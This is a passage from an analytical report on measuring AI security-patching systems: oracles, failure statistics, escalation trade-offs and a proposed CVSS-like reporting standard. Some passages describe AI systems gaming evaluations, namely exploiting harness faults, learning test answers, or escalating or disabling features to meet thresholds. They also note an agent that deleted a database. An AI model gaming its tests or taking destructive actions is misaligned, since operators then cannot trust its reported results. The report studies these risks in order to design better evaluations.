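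There is good evidence that people can find errors in patches that have passed the tests. In Google's experiment, reviewers rejected half of the sanitizer patches that passed the reproduction test. Reviewers also rejected many of the laboratory agents' passing patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws. But Google's reviewers could compare patches with the known fix, and reviewers in both studies were looking for mistakes as part of a research project. A busy maintainer reviewing a patch for a newly found flaw will probably notice fewer errors.

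The risk of waiting varies greatly between flaws. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a VMware vCenter flaw that attackers exploited for more than two months before a fix came out. It also reports Google's finding that at least one group of attackers can now turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human involvement, which makes it especially risky for operators to delay applying a published fix. Patches awaiting review in open-source projects carry a similar risk if the public can read them.

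Attackers leave most flaws alone. VulnCheck tracked 442 CVEs from Anthropic's work and found evidence of attacks on only two (0.45%). The true number may be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed and some of the flaws had only recently become public. Still, an operator could reasonably let most patches wait for a careful review and rush only the patches for flaws under attack.

Help Net Security reports that Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, lets Ubuntu Pro subscribers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them. A customer with an exposed server may welcome the option. But customers who test the patches themselves take on part of the review, and the time they spend would not appear in any figures Canonical published.

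It is plausible that overloaded reviewers approve patches too readily, but there is little direct evidence of this in security patching. The load is well documented. Gascón writes in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software. The OpenJS Foundation's team, which assigns CVE numbers for many of these projects, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. It still published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total so far. Gascón does not measure whether review quality suffered, and the figures from Glasswing and Patch the Planet don't show how often maintainers later had to correct a patch they had accepted.

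The evidence that model reviewers approve too readily is stronger. In Google's experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of the validator that read the full record of the agent's work approved 64% of the bad patches that had passed the build and regression tests. A version that judged patches against a specification approved 28%. Replacing an overworked maintainer with a model may therefore shorten the review queue without catching more errors, although newer models may do better.

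An operator could measure how workload affects its reviewers by adding patches with known faults to the review queue, blocking them from release, and recording how many the reviewers catch in quiet and busy weeks. This would show how often reviewers notice a wrong patch, a figure that the escalation rule requires and that none of the programmes publishes.

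## Reporting the measures together

Before letting a system deploy its own fixes, an operator would want at least six kinds of evidence. None of the main cases provides all six:

| Case | Function | Speed | Remaining exploits | New flaws | Rollback and recovery | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Generated tests | Yes | Organisers' or rivals' attacks | Not counted separately | Not scored | No |
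| AI Cyber Challenge | Tests and human review | No | All collected attacks | Not counted separately | No | No |
| Le and colleagues' 112 bugs | Regression and maintainers' tests | No | Known attack only | No | No | No |
| AutoPatchBench | Comparison with a trusted fix | No | Original crash and ten minutes of fuzzing | Not counted separately | No | No |
| 1Password study | Graders' judgement | No | All known routes | Yes | No | No |
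| Cambronero and colleagues' two filters | Hidden tests or human review | No | Known failure, for some bugs | No | No | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Machines online | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | No |
| PocketOS | Lost service and data | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | No |

The only two detailed records of recovery come from changes that were not security fixes. These records therefore don't show how often an AI-written security fix fails in a real service, or how long the service then takes to recover.

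Across the studies, success rates fell sharply as evaluators added checks. The rate fell from 90.2% to 60.7% for Opus 4.7 on the 112 bugs, and from 64.6% to 4.4% for Llama 4 Maverick on AutoPatchBench. Adding requirements can't raise the share of patches that meet them all, so the size of the fall is more informative than the fall itself. It shows how many bad patches the weaker oracle accepted.

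Success rates from different cases are not comparable. Opus 4.7 passed the maintainers' tests for 60.7% of the 112 bugs. In the 1Password study, only 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes, even though one of its two models was the newer Opus 4.8. The lower rate does not mean that the models got worse, because 1Password chose six hard flaws, included false guidance in some prompts and required a patch to close every known route.

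Multiplying the rates for two measures doesn't reliably give the share of patches that succeed on both. Multiplying Opus 4.7's rates for stopping the crash and passing the maintainers' tests gives 55%, but 60.7% of its patches did both. The product is too low because nearly every patch that passes a maintainers' test also stops the crash. Le and colleagues found one exception among 734 outcomes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against the same mistake with systems of several AI agents, because agents that run the same model tend to fail together.

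### Two systems with the same number of clean fixes

In an invented example, an operator gives the same 1,000 flaws to two systems. System A tries to patch them all. System B patches 700 and escalates the other 300.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches attempted | 1,000 | 700 |
| Flaws escalated | 0 | 300 |
| Patches that pass the test | 900 | 650 |
| Passing patches that leave an exploit path | 270 | 52 |
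| Passing patches that break the service | 45 | 13 |
| Clean fixes, if no patch fails in both ways | 585 | 585 |

A has the higher pass rate across all 1,000 flaws, at 90% to 65%, but B leads by 92.9% to 90% when only attempts are counted. Pan and colleagues would count an escalation as a success if the system recognised that it could not support a conclusion. If all 300 of B's escalations met that condition, B would lead by 95% to 90%. An operator using this rule would have to check the reasons for each escalation, because otherwise a system could score 100% by escalating everything.

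The two systems deliver the same number of clean fixes, but A wrongly marks 270 exploitable flaws as closed, compared with 52 for B. None of these pass rates shows either fact.

B leaves staff with 250 more visible cases to handle than A (300 escalated flaws and 50 failed patches, compared with 100 failed patches), but it also produces 250 fewer bad patches that pass the test (65 instead of 315). If each case takes two hours, B requires two extra hours of staff time for each bad patch avoided.

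That is a worthwhile trade-off only if staff finish handling the cases. Until they do, B has 402 open flaws, compared with 370 for A.

The tie at 585 also depends on no patch failing in both ways. If every patch that broke the service also left an exploit path, A would have 630 clean fixes and B would have 598. Evaluators should therefore publish how many patches had each combination of failures, as well as the total for each kind of failure.

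### A minimum report

A minimum report would give every result as a count with its denominator. It would also include how severe the failures were, how long the observation lasted and what it could have missed. The time windows below are examples.

| Measure | Denominator | Severity of harm | Time window | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fixes | All flaws received, with attempts shown separately | Severity of the flaws still open | The whole evaluation | Differences between flaws and between runs |
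| Remaining exploits | Patches that passed the test | Access an attacker needs and gains | Hours of attack testing, then 90 days in service | Attacks nobody tried |
| New flaws | Patches that passed the test | Access an attacker needs and gains | The same | Flaws that reviewers overlooked |
| Lost function | Fixes deployed | Users affected, hours lost and data lost | 30 days after deployment | Rare inputs |
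| Lost speed | Fixes deployed | Delay for typical and slowest requests | Equal periods before and after deployment | Changes in traffic |
| Rollback and recovery | Failed fixes and affected machines | Machines down, data lost and hours the flaw was open again | Until every machine works or its owner gives up on it | Failures nobody noticed |
| Escalation | Cases that needed a person and cases that did not | Harm from missed escalations and from waiting | From handover to decision | Small samples of escalated cases |

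An average is a poor way to report severity because it can hide a few disastrous failures among many trivial ones. For example, an agent that deleted a database would still have an excellent average if its other 1,000 actions succeeded. The evaluator should therefore count the failures in each severity class and describe every failure in the worst class.

The evaluator should also name the exact version of the system. According to Pan and colleagues, evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid after the model, the prompt or a tool changes, so an operator who replaces the model every month can't simply add this month's successful deployments to last month's.

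Each rate also needs a confidence interval. In Meta's AutoPatchBench trial, Gemini 1.5 Pro's patches passed every automatic check for 5.3% of the 113 flaws, and Llama 4 Maverick's did for 10.6%. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 2.5% to 11% for Gemini and 6% to 18% for Llama, which are wide because there were so few flaws. The intervals overlap, and Meta drew no conclusion about which model was better.

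A statistical range does not cover faults in the harness. Le and colleagues warn that a fault affecting only 5% of cases can reverse the order of two systems on a leaderboard. Reporting the cause of each failure gives readers a chance to spot such faults.

Testing each flaw only once also hides how much the system's results vary. Team Atlanta ran each configuration once in its 2026 tests because people had to check the patches. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, instead ran every task five times when they tested 15 models on web research and customer service. They calculated consistency for each task and averaged the results:

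consistency = (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

Suppose one system repairs the same six flaws out of ten in every run, which gives it a success rate of 60% and a consistency of 1. Another system repairs each of the ten flaws in three runs out of five, so its success rate is also 60%, but its consistency is only 0.04. An operator could learn which kinds of flaw not to assign to the first system, but the second system's failures would show no such pattern. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all the models they tested, including recent ones.

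### Why rare failures need large samples

A system with no observed failures may still be unsafe. If 1% of fixes fail, independently of each other, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 deployments is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 deployments without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 fixes a year, a 1% rate would mean about 100 failures.

The general formula, for n deployments without a failure, is:

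highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n for large n

| Independent deployments without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Installing one fix on 300 machines is not 300 independent deployments, because a fault in the fix may affect them all. CrowdStrike's four earlier rules all used the wildcard that hid the fault, so running them on more machines would not have exposed it. Even if the four rules had been independent tests, their success would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%.

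Milder clustering also matters. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases of self-driving test cars in California leaving autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected of independent events, which made the margin of error about 1.4 times as large. Waymo's cars appeared to be improving slightly when judged with the smaller margin, but the trend was indistinguishable from no change with the larger one.

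If faulty fixes clustered to the same degree, 300 deployments would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate would rise to about 2%. An operator that has seen no failures can't measure the clustering directly, but it should at least count different fixes separately from installations of the same fix.

Waiting for thousands of deployments may be impractical. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which evaluators create conditions that make failure more likely, such as broken tools or misleading inputs. For a repair system, evaluators could interrupt installations or supply false bug reports. These tests find weaknesses sooner, but the failure rate under such conditions does not measure how often fixes fail in normal use.

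### One score or several thresholds

A single score is useful when somebody has to make a choice. Contest organisers have to pick a winner, and a developer training a model needs a reward to maximise. A buyer given seven separate figures has to weigh them against each other anyway, and if the formula for a single score is published, other people can at least criticise its weights.

How a formula combines its terms affects whether a system's strength on one measure can offset its weakness on another. Price and colleagues multiplied the terms of the Cyber Grand Challenge score. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA instead added the points for discovery and repair, as the formula in *ATLANTIS* shows, so a team could make up for weak repairs with strong discoveries.

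The weights in a combined score can determine which system ranks first. Systems A and B deliver the same number of clean fixes, but A produces 250 more bad patches and B refers 250 more cases to staff. A formula that penalizes all bad patches equally will rank B first if it penalizes a bad patch more than a referral, and A first if it penalizes a bad patch less. Readers who see only the final scores can't tell which weighting the designers chose.

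Severity weights create a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score from the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity

They set severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A system that causes low-severity harm in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes high-severity harm in 1%. Few operators would consider four briefly slow pages as bad as one deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, which covers only consistency, robustness and predictability, because averaging would hide rare disasters. They treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint.

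They also suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into production. An agent then couldn't compensate for deleting databases by patching more flaws. The thresholds can depend on how much the agent does alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can still help a person who checks its work, but may be unacceptable without supervision.

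Thresholds also have weaknesses. A system just below a limit may be no worse than one just above it, and a developer has little reason to improve a system once it has passed. With a small sample, a strict threshold can also reject good systems. An operator who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of fixes fail might require 300 deployments without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time. With 3,000 deployments, the operator could allow up to 20 failures at the same level of confidence, and the system would pass about 92% of the time.

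Separate figures, with thresholds for the most serious harms, are better than a combined score for deciding whether to deploy a system live. A combined score can then rank the systems that meet the thresholds, provided that the evaluator publishes the weights and underlying counts so that an operator can recalculate it.

Any published target creates an incentive to game it. Price and colleagues designed their scoring on the principle that "you get what you measure", but teams made room for general protections by stripping padding from the programs. An operator judged on its rollback rate could leave harmful fixes in place, and a vendor judged on wrong patches could make its system escalate anything difficult. Using a set of thresholds makes gaming harder, because a system that escalated everything would fall below a minimum for coverage.

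Price and colleagues recommend testing a scoring rule by imagining teams with extreme strategies, including one that does nothing. For patching, an evaluator could test the rule on a system that escalates every flaw and another that disables every vulnerable feature. If either passes, the evaluator has left out a threshold or set one too low. The evaluator can publish the definitions of the measures but keep the test flaws and attacks private, and replace them regularly. Keeping the measures themselves secret is a poor defence against gaming, since secrecy led some Cyber Grand Challenge teams to optimise for the wrong ones.

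## How a shared standard could be agreed

The minimum report helps an operator judge one system. Comparing two vendors' systems is harder, because each vendor can choose its own definitions. Security companies had the same problem when rating the severity of flaws in the early 2000s. They partly solved it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10.

### How CVSS began and spread

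In July 2003, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, commissioned a common way to rate flaws. Symantec, Cisco, Internet Security Systems and the response centre CERT/CC each had its own rating system, and their ratings were incompatible. NIAC's *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) lists engineers from all four in the study group, along with others from Microsoft, Qualys and eBay. The reviewers included staff of a railway, a water company and a hospital, who would have to use the scores. The designers made the system free for anyone to use because they expected a closed standard to die out.

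In November 2004, NIAC (2004) recommended that federal agencies use CVSS, that the Department of Homeland Security promote it worldwide, and that the government help find it a permanent home. According to The Daily Swig's *Behind the scenes at the world's most popular security vulnerability scoring system* (2019), the council chose the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, as that home. Cisco's *FIRST Urges Wide-Scale Adoption of New Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (2005) announced that twelve organisations, including IBM and Qualys, had agreed to test the system at their own companies.

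The first version of CVSS had not had wide peer review, and users soon found serious faults. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) describes how FIRST's working group repaired it. Several organisations scored the same flaws, compared their results and looked for the cause of each disagreement. For example, some analysts rated a common type of web flaw by the harm to the server, and others by the harm to its visitors. Analysts also disagreed about which attack to score when a flaw allowed two. The group drafted a rule for each problem and voted on it. The rule for two attacks required analysts to score both and keep the higher result.

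The group also rescored old flaws, because it already knew how much they had mattered in practice. Statisticians from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checked the formulas. The work took about two years and ended with version 2 in June 2007. FIRST has since opened revisions to the public. Red Hat (2023), a member of the group, reports that it worked through every public comment before releasing version 4.0 on 1 November 2023.

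CVSS probably spread because it was free, major companies had helped to write it, and it was quick to use. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) found that an assessment takes about five minutes on average. Many companies didn't even have to do their own scoring, because the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, published scores.

### What CVSS did not settle

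In the same study, Wunder and colleagues tested whether people score flaws consistently by asking 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaw. The users disagreed about where an attacker has to be, whether a victim has to do something, and whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last question resembles the one about web flaws that divided analysts in 2006, so 17 years of revisions had not resolved it.

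Nine months later, 59 of the users rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person rated four flaws, so if every rating was equally likely to change, about a quarter of the ratings changed. Problems with the metrics explained the errors better than a user's experience did. About 85% of the users considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

NIAC had promised that CVSS would measure "severity and risk", with an adjustment for each organisation's own systems. That adjustment is optional, and critics cited by Wunder and colleagues say companies often treat the unadjusted score as a measure of risk. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) notes that version 3.1 included a warning against this in 2019. A patching standard with a compulsory laboratory test and an optional operating record would invite the same misuse,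 because vendors would advertise the laboratory score alone.

CVSS also did not settle who decides a flaw's severity when people disagree. In daniel.haxx.se's *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), curl's lead developer describes a flaw that curl's security team rated low and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated 9.1, or critical. Still, in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, Manion accepts that CVSS can make a dispute with a vendor more concrete, for instance by focusing it on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network.

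NVD has measured such disagreements for years. Its *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* explains that NVD compares its own values with each organisation's for the last 40 flaws that organisation submitted. Under CVSS 3.1, each flaw has eight values, which makes 320 comparisons. An organisation reaches the middle grade by matching 70% of them and the top grade by matching 95%. NVD audits organisations with the top grade less often, which rewards them for agreeing with NVD whether or not NVD is right.

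GitHub matched NVD on 262 of the 320 values (81.9%), according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), but the two organisations agreed on all eight values for only three of the 40 flaws. Of the 58 mismatches, 19 concerned attack complexity, which GitHub rated "high" and NVD "low" every time. The two were probably reading the definition differently, so clearer wording might remove about a third of the mismatches.

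Submissions to the catalogue of flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog built up. NIST (2026), which runs NVD, therefore announced in April 2026 that it would no longer routinely add its own severity score when the submitter had already supplied one. A body that checked patches by hand could develop a backlog much sooner, since one study of six flaws produced 6,480 patches.

### Drafts and adopted texts in 2026

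Official bodies worked on several related subjects in 2026, but none of the texts or programmes described here is an adopted standard for automated patching. CVSS 4.0, which is an adopted standard, rates vulnerabilities rather than repairs.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on benchmark tests for language models in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University commented that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and urged NIST to give reliability equal standing. Operators could make the same argument about pass rates.

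CAISI also launched an initiative on AI agents in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The announcement contained no rules for testing agents.

Two other NIST projects could help with parts of a patching standard. NIST's AI 800-3 describes statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark results and applies them to 22 models. The second is a new programme that tests models on data they have not seen, though it starts with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

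Outside NIST, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July. The network excluded agent evaluations from the document's scope, although it considers many of the practices relevant to them. In February, the standards consortium OASIS (2026) released a draft of a new version of its security advisory format. Vendors could use the format to share the status of a fix, but they would still need an agreed way to measure whether the fix worked.

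### Eight decisions

A patching standard would need rules on at least eight points. The rules below are suggestions. The last column shows what a laboratory can measure and what only an operator can report.

| Decision | Possible rule | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | Count distinct flaws, and show patches and installations separately | Laboratories for flaws and patches, operators for installations |
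| Denominator | Include every flaw the system received, even if it refused or ran out of time | Both |
| Level of oracle | Label the security check and the function check separately | Laboratories, except for checks in live service |
| Harness disclosure | Publish the prompt, tools, network access, time limit and number of runs | Laboratories |
| Withheld tests | Publish the definitions, but keep current test flaws and attacks private | Laboratories |
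| Observation window | Watch for lost function for 30 days and for new attacks for 90 | Operators |
| Incident | Count any deployed fix that costs users function, speed or data, or leaves the flaw open | Operators |
| Version | Print the standard's version beside every result | Both |

For the oracle, the group could borrow an idea from CVSS. Each score comes with a short string of letters that records the judgements behind it, so anyone can recalculate the score or dispute a particular judgement. A patching result could carry a similar label. Suppose the standard defined three levels of security check and three of function check:

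- S1: the known attack
- S2: variants that the repair system has not seen
- S3: every known route to the flaw
- F1: the project's own regression tests
- F2: the maintainers' tests or a comparison with a trusted fix
- F3: a period in live service

Codex's results on *PatchBench* would then be about 97% at S1, 82% at S2 and 59% at S2 and F2 together. A vendor could still advertise the 97%, but a buyer would see from the label that this figure covered only the known attack.

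Labels alone would not make two results comparable, because two laboratories could both report S2 after using very different attacks. Le and colleagues argue that a success rate has meaning only relative to the information the harness gives the agent. Their reporting checklist covers most of what a laboratory should disclose.

The definition of an incident needs particularly careful wording because operators would report their own incidents. Under the rule in the table, an operator would have to count a harmful patch even if it kept the patch in place, so it could not improve its record by refusing to roll back. A bad fix on a million machines would count as one incident, and the operator would report the number of machines with it. The operator would also have to report any incident it discovered after the window closed and mark it as late.

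Laboratories can give two systems the same flaws under the same conditions, which an operator can rarely do. They can also rehearse a rollback on a copy of a service. But only operators know how long their customers went without a service, how much data they lost and how long patches waited for a reviewer. The standard should cover laboratory and operator evidence in separate parts, and require both before a vendor claims its system is fit to deploy fixes on its own.

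### From definitions to a maintained version

The CVSS group compared scores only after releasing the first version of its standard. A group writing a patching standard could compare them before release, in a pilot where several testers score the same patches.

The AI Cyber Challenge is a precedent for such trials. Zhang and colleagues report in their *SoK* that the organisers held several internal rounds between January and March 2025, followed by three unscored rounds for the teams. The rounds exposed faults in the organisers' and teams' systems, which both groups corrected before the final.

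CAISI or FIRST could begin the pilot by bringing together vendors, operators, maintainers and benchmark builders to write common definitions. Five laboratories could then score the same 200 patches. They would not have to generate new ones, because 1Password has released all of its patches. The organisers should add patches whose faults they already know, such as PyYAML's blacklist or the patches that repeat the off-by-one error in Copy Fail. These would serve the same purpose as the old flaws that the CVSS group rescored.

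Each laboratory would score the patches twice, first with its own harness, built from the written definitions, and then with one harness shared by all five. The shared harness would package each flaw in a container, as in Le and colleagues' study. Disagreements that disappeared in the second round would probably have been caused by differences between the harnesses. Any that remained would point to the definitions, to human judgement or to flaws that behave differently from run to run.

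Measuring agreement requires some care. Suppose two laboratories each pass 160 of the 200 patches and agree on 180. They report the same pass rate of 80%, yet they disagree about 20 patches. If they had passed patches at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 136:

chance agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

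A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The organisers should calculate it separately for security and function, because a high overall figure could hide frequent disagreement about which patches remain exploitable. They should also ask the laboratories to repeat part of the work months later, as Wunder and colleagues did with their raters.

If all five laboratories missed the off-by-one error, they would agree perfectly about those patches and still be wrong, so the organisers should report separately how many of the known faults each laboratory found. Before the pilot starts, they could set minimums for agreement and for faults found, then rewrite any definition whose results fall below either one.

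After the pilot, some organisation would have to maintain the standard. FIRST has experience with CVSS. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) advised the AI Cyber Challenge and works with open-source maintainers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs shared benchmarks for machine learning. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC could adopt the definitions later, once they were stable.

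| Step | Who could do it | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write common definitions | CAISI or FIRST, with vendors, operators and maintainers | Claims that buyers can compare | Vendors can no longer choose a flattering denominator |
| Run the pilot | University laboratories, benchmark builders and security companies | Early discovery of faults in their own harnesses | Staff time, and some embarrassment if their scores are wrong |
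| Measure agreement | NIST or another group that did not score the patches | Evidence about which definitions work | Time, and goodwill if it has to reject a popular measure |
| Maintain the standard | FIRST, OpenSSF or MLCommons | Influence over how the industry measures repairs | A permanent bill for new tests and disputes |

Maintainers would benefit if fewer bad patches reached them, but many are volunteers, so the organisers should pay them for their time. Small vendors might struggle to pay for testing. If vendors fund the work, they should pay into a common pool instead of hiring the laboratory that scores them.

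The definitions and the test flaws should have separate revision schedules. Vendors and operators need the definitions to stay the same long enough for results to show a trend, perhaps two years, but the test flaws may need replacing every few months. Whenever the definitions change, laboratories should score one set of patches under both versions to show how much of any change in results comes from the new rules. The CVSS group did something similar when it scored every flaw in NIST's database with the new formula and compared the results with version 1.

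### Will operators report their failures?

Operators have good reasons to keep quiet about failures. A detailed report could help an attacker, upset customers or provide evidence for a lawsuit. CrowdStrike published a full account of its faulty update, but the failure was already public because it had crashed millions of computers. An operator whose patch quietly corrupted a few records would have less to gain from telling anyone.

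Aviation has dealt with a similar problem through confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States. It removes details that could identify the people involved before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people can report to it without going to the body that might punish them.

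FIRST could play a similar role for patching, since its members already respond to security incidents. But it cannot waive penalties, and removing names would not protect an operator whose failure had been in the news. Regulators or lawmakers would have to provide any legal protection. Operators could also delay their reports until they had fixed the flaw.

Confidential reports can show how systems fail but not how often, because people choose whether to submit them, as NASA warns about its own reports. To measure failure rates, a smaller group of operators would have to count every deployment as well as every failure, and let an auditor check the counts.

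If ten of these operators each had 300 deployments without a failure, they could pool their records to rule out failure rates above about 0.1%, a limit ten times lower than any of them could set alone. This works only if they use the same version of the system and deploy different fixes. Large customers could help by asking for these counts in their contracts. The objection remains serious, and a voluntary scheme would probably begin with operators whose records were already good.

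### Will vendors tune their systems to the test?

Vendors will try to score well, and some of that effort would be useful. A system that improves because its developers studied many kinds of attack has become better at repair. The effort is harmful when a system learns particular answers or exploits faults in the harness.

Withheld tests are the best defence, as long as the testers keep replacing them. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of its flaws by hand so that the answers would not be in the models' training data. Preparing each project for the semifinal took significant engineering. The organisers streamlined this for the final by building every challenge on Google's OSS-Fuzz service, but they still had to work with its team to add some priority projects it did not yet support.

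Keeping the flaws secret is harder when the vendor also runs the model. The laboratory has to send code to the vendor's servers during the test, so the vendor could see the flaw even without being given the answer. The laboratory could require the vendor to delete the data but might be unable to check that it had. It would be safer to treat each flaw as public once the code has been sent to a vendor, and to test competing systems at the same time.

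Testers can also look for signs of tuning by comparing a system's scores on published flaws with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty. If a system repairs 80% of the published flaws and 50% of the new ones, a buyer should rely on the second figure. Difficulty is hard to match, so a small gap would be weak evidence of tuning. The operating record is a further check, because a vendor can't prepare for every fault that real traffic exposes.

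### Would a standard come too early?

The history of CVSS partly supports this objection. People came to use its unadjusted score as a measure of risk despite the warnings, and NVD still supports scores under version 2, from 2007. More than four years passed between versions 3.1 and 4.0. At that pace, a patching standard written for today's agents could be badly out of date before its first revision.

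But waiting also has drawbacks. Vendors already advertise figures such as Qualys's rollback rate of "below 0.1%" without publishing a denominator, and buyers still have to compare them. CVSS replaced a collection of incompatible ratings, and its users found many of the faults in version 1 only because several organisations were applying the same rules.

The group can reduce the risk by standardising the definitions and the report format before it sets any pass mark. If laboratories and operators publish their underlying counts, researchers can recalculate old results when someone finds a better measure, although they could not recover evidence that was never collected, such as the results of attacks nobody ran. The first version could also carry an expiry date, so that its users would have to review it.

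No pass mark should be set until the pilot shows that laboratories can agree on which patches work. Once contracts and insurance policies refer to a score, vendors and buyers will have reasons to resist changing it.
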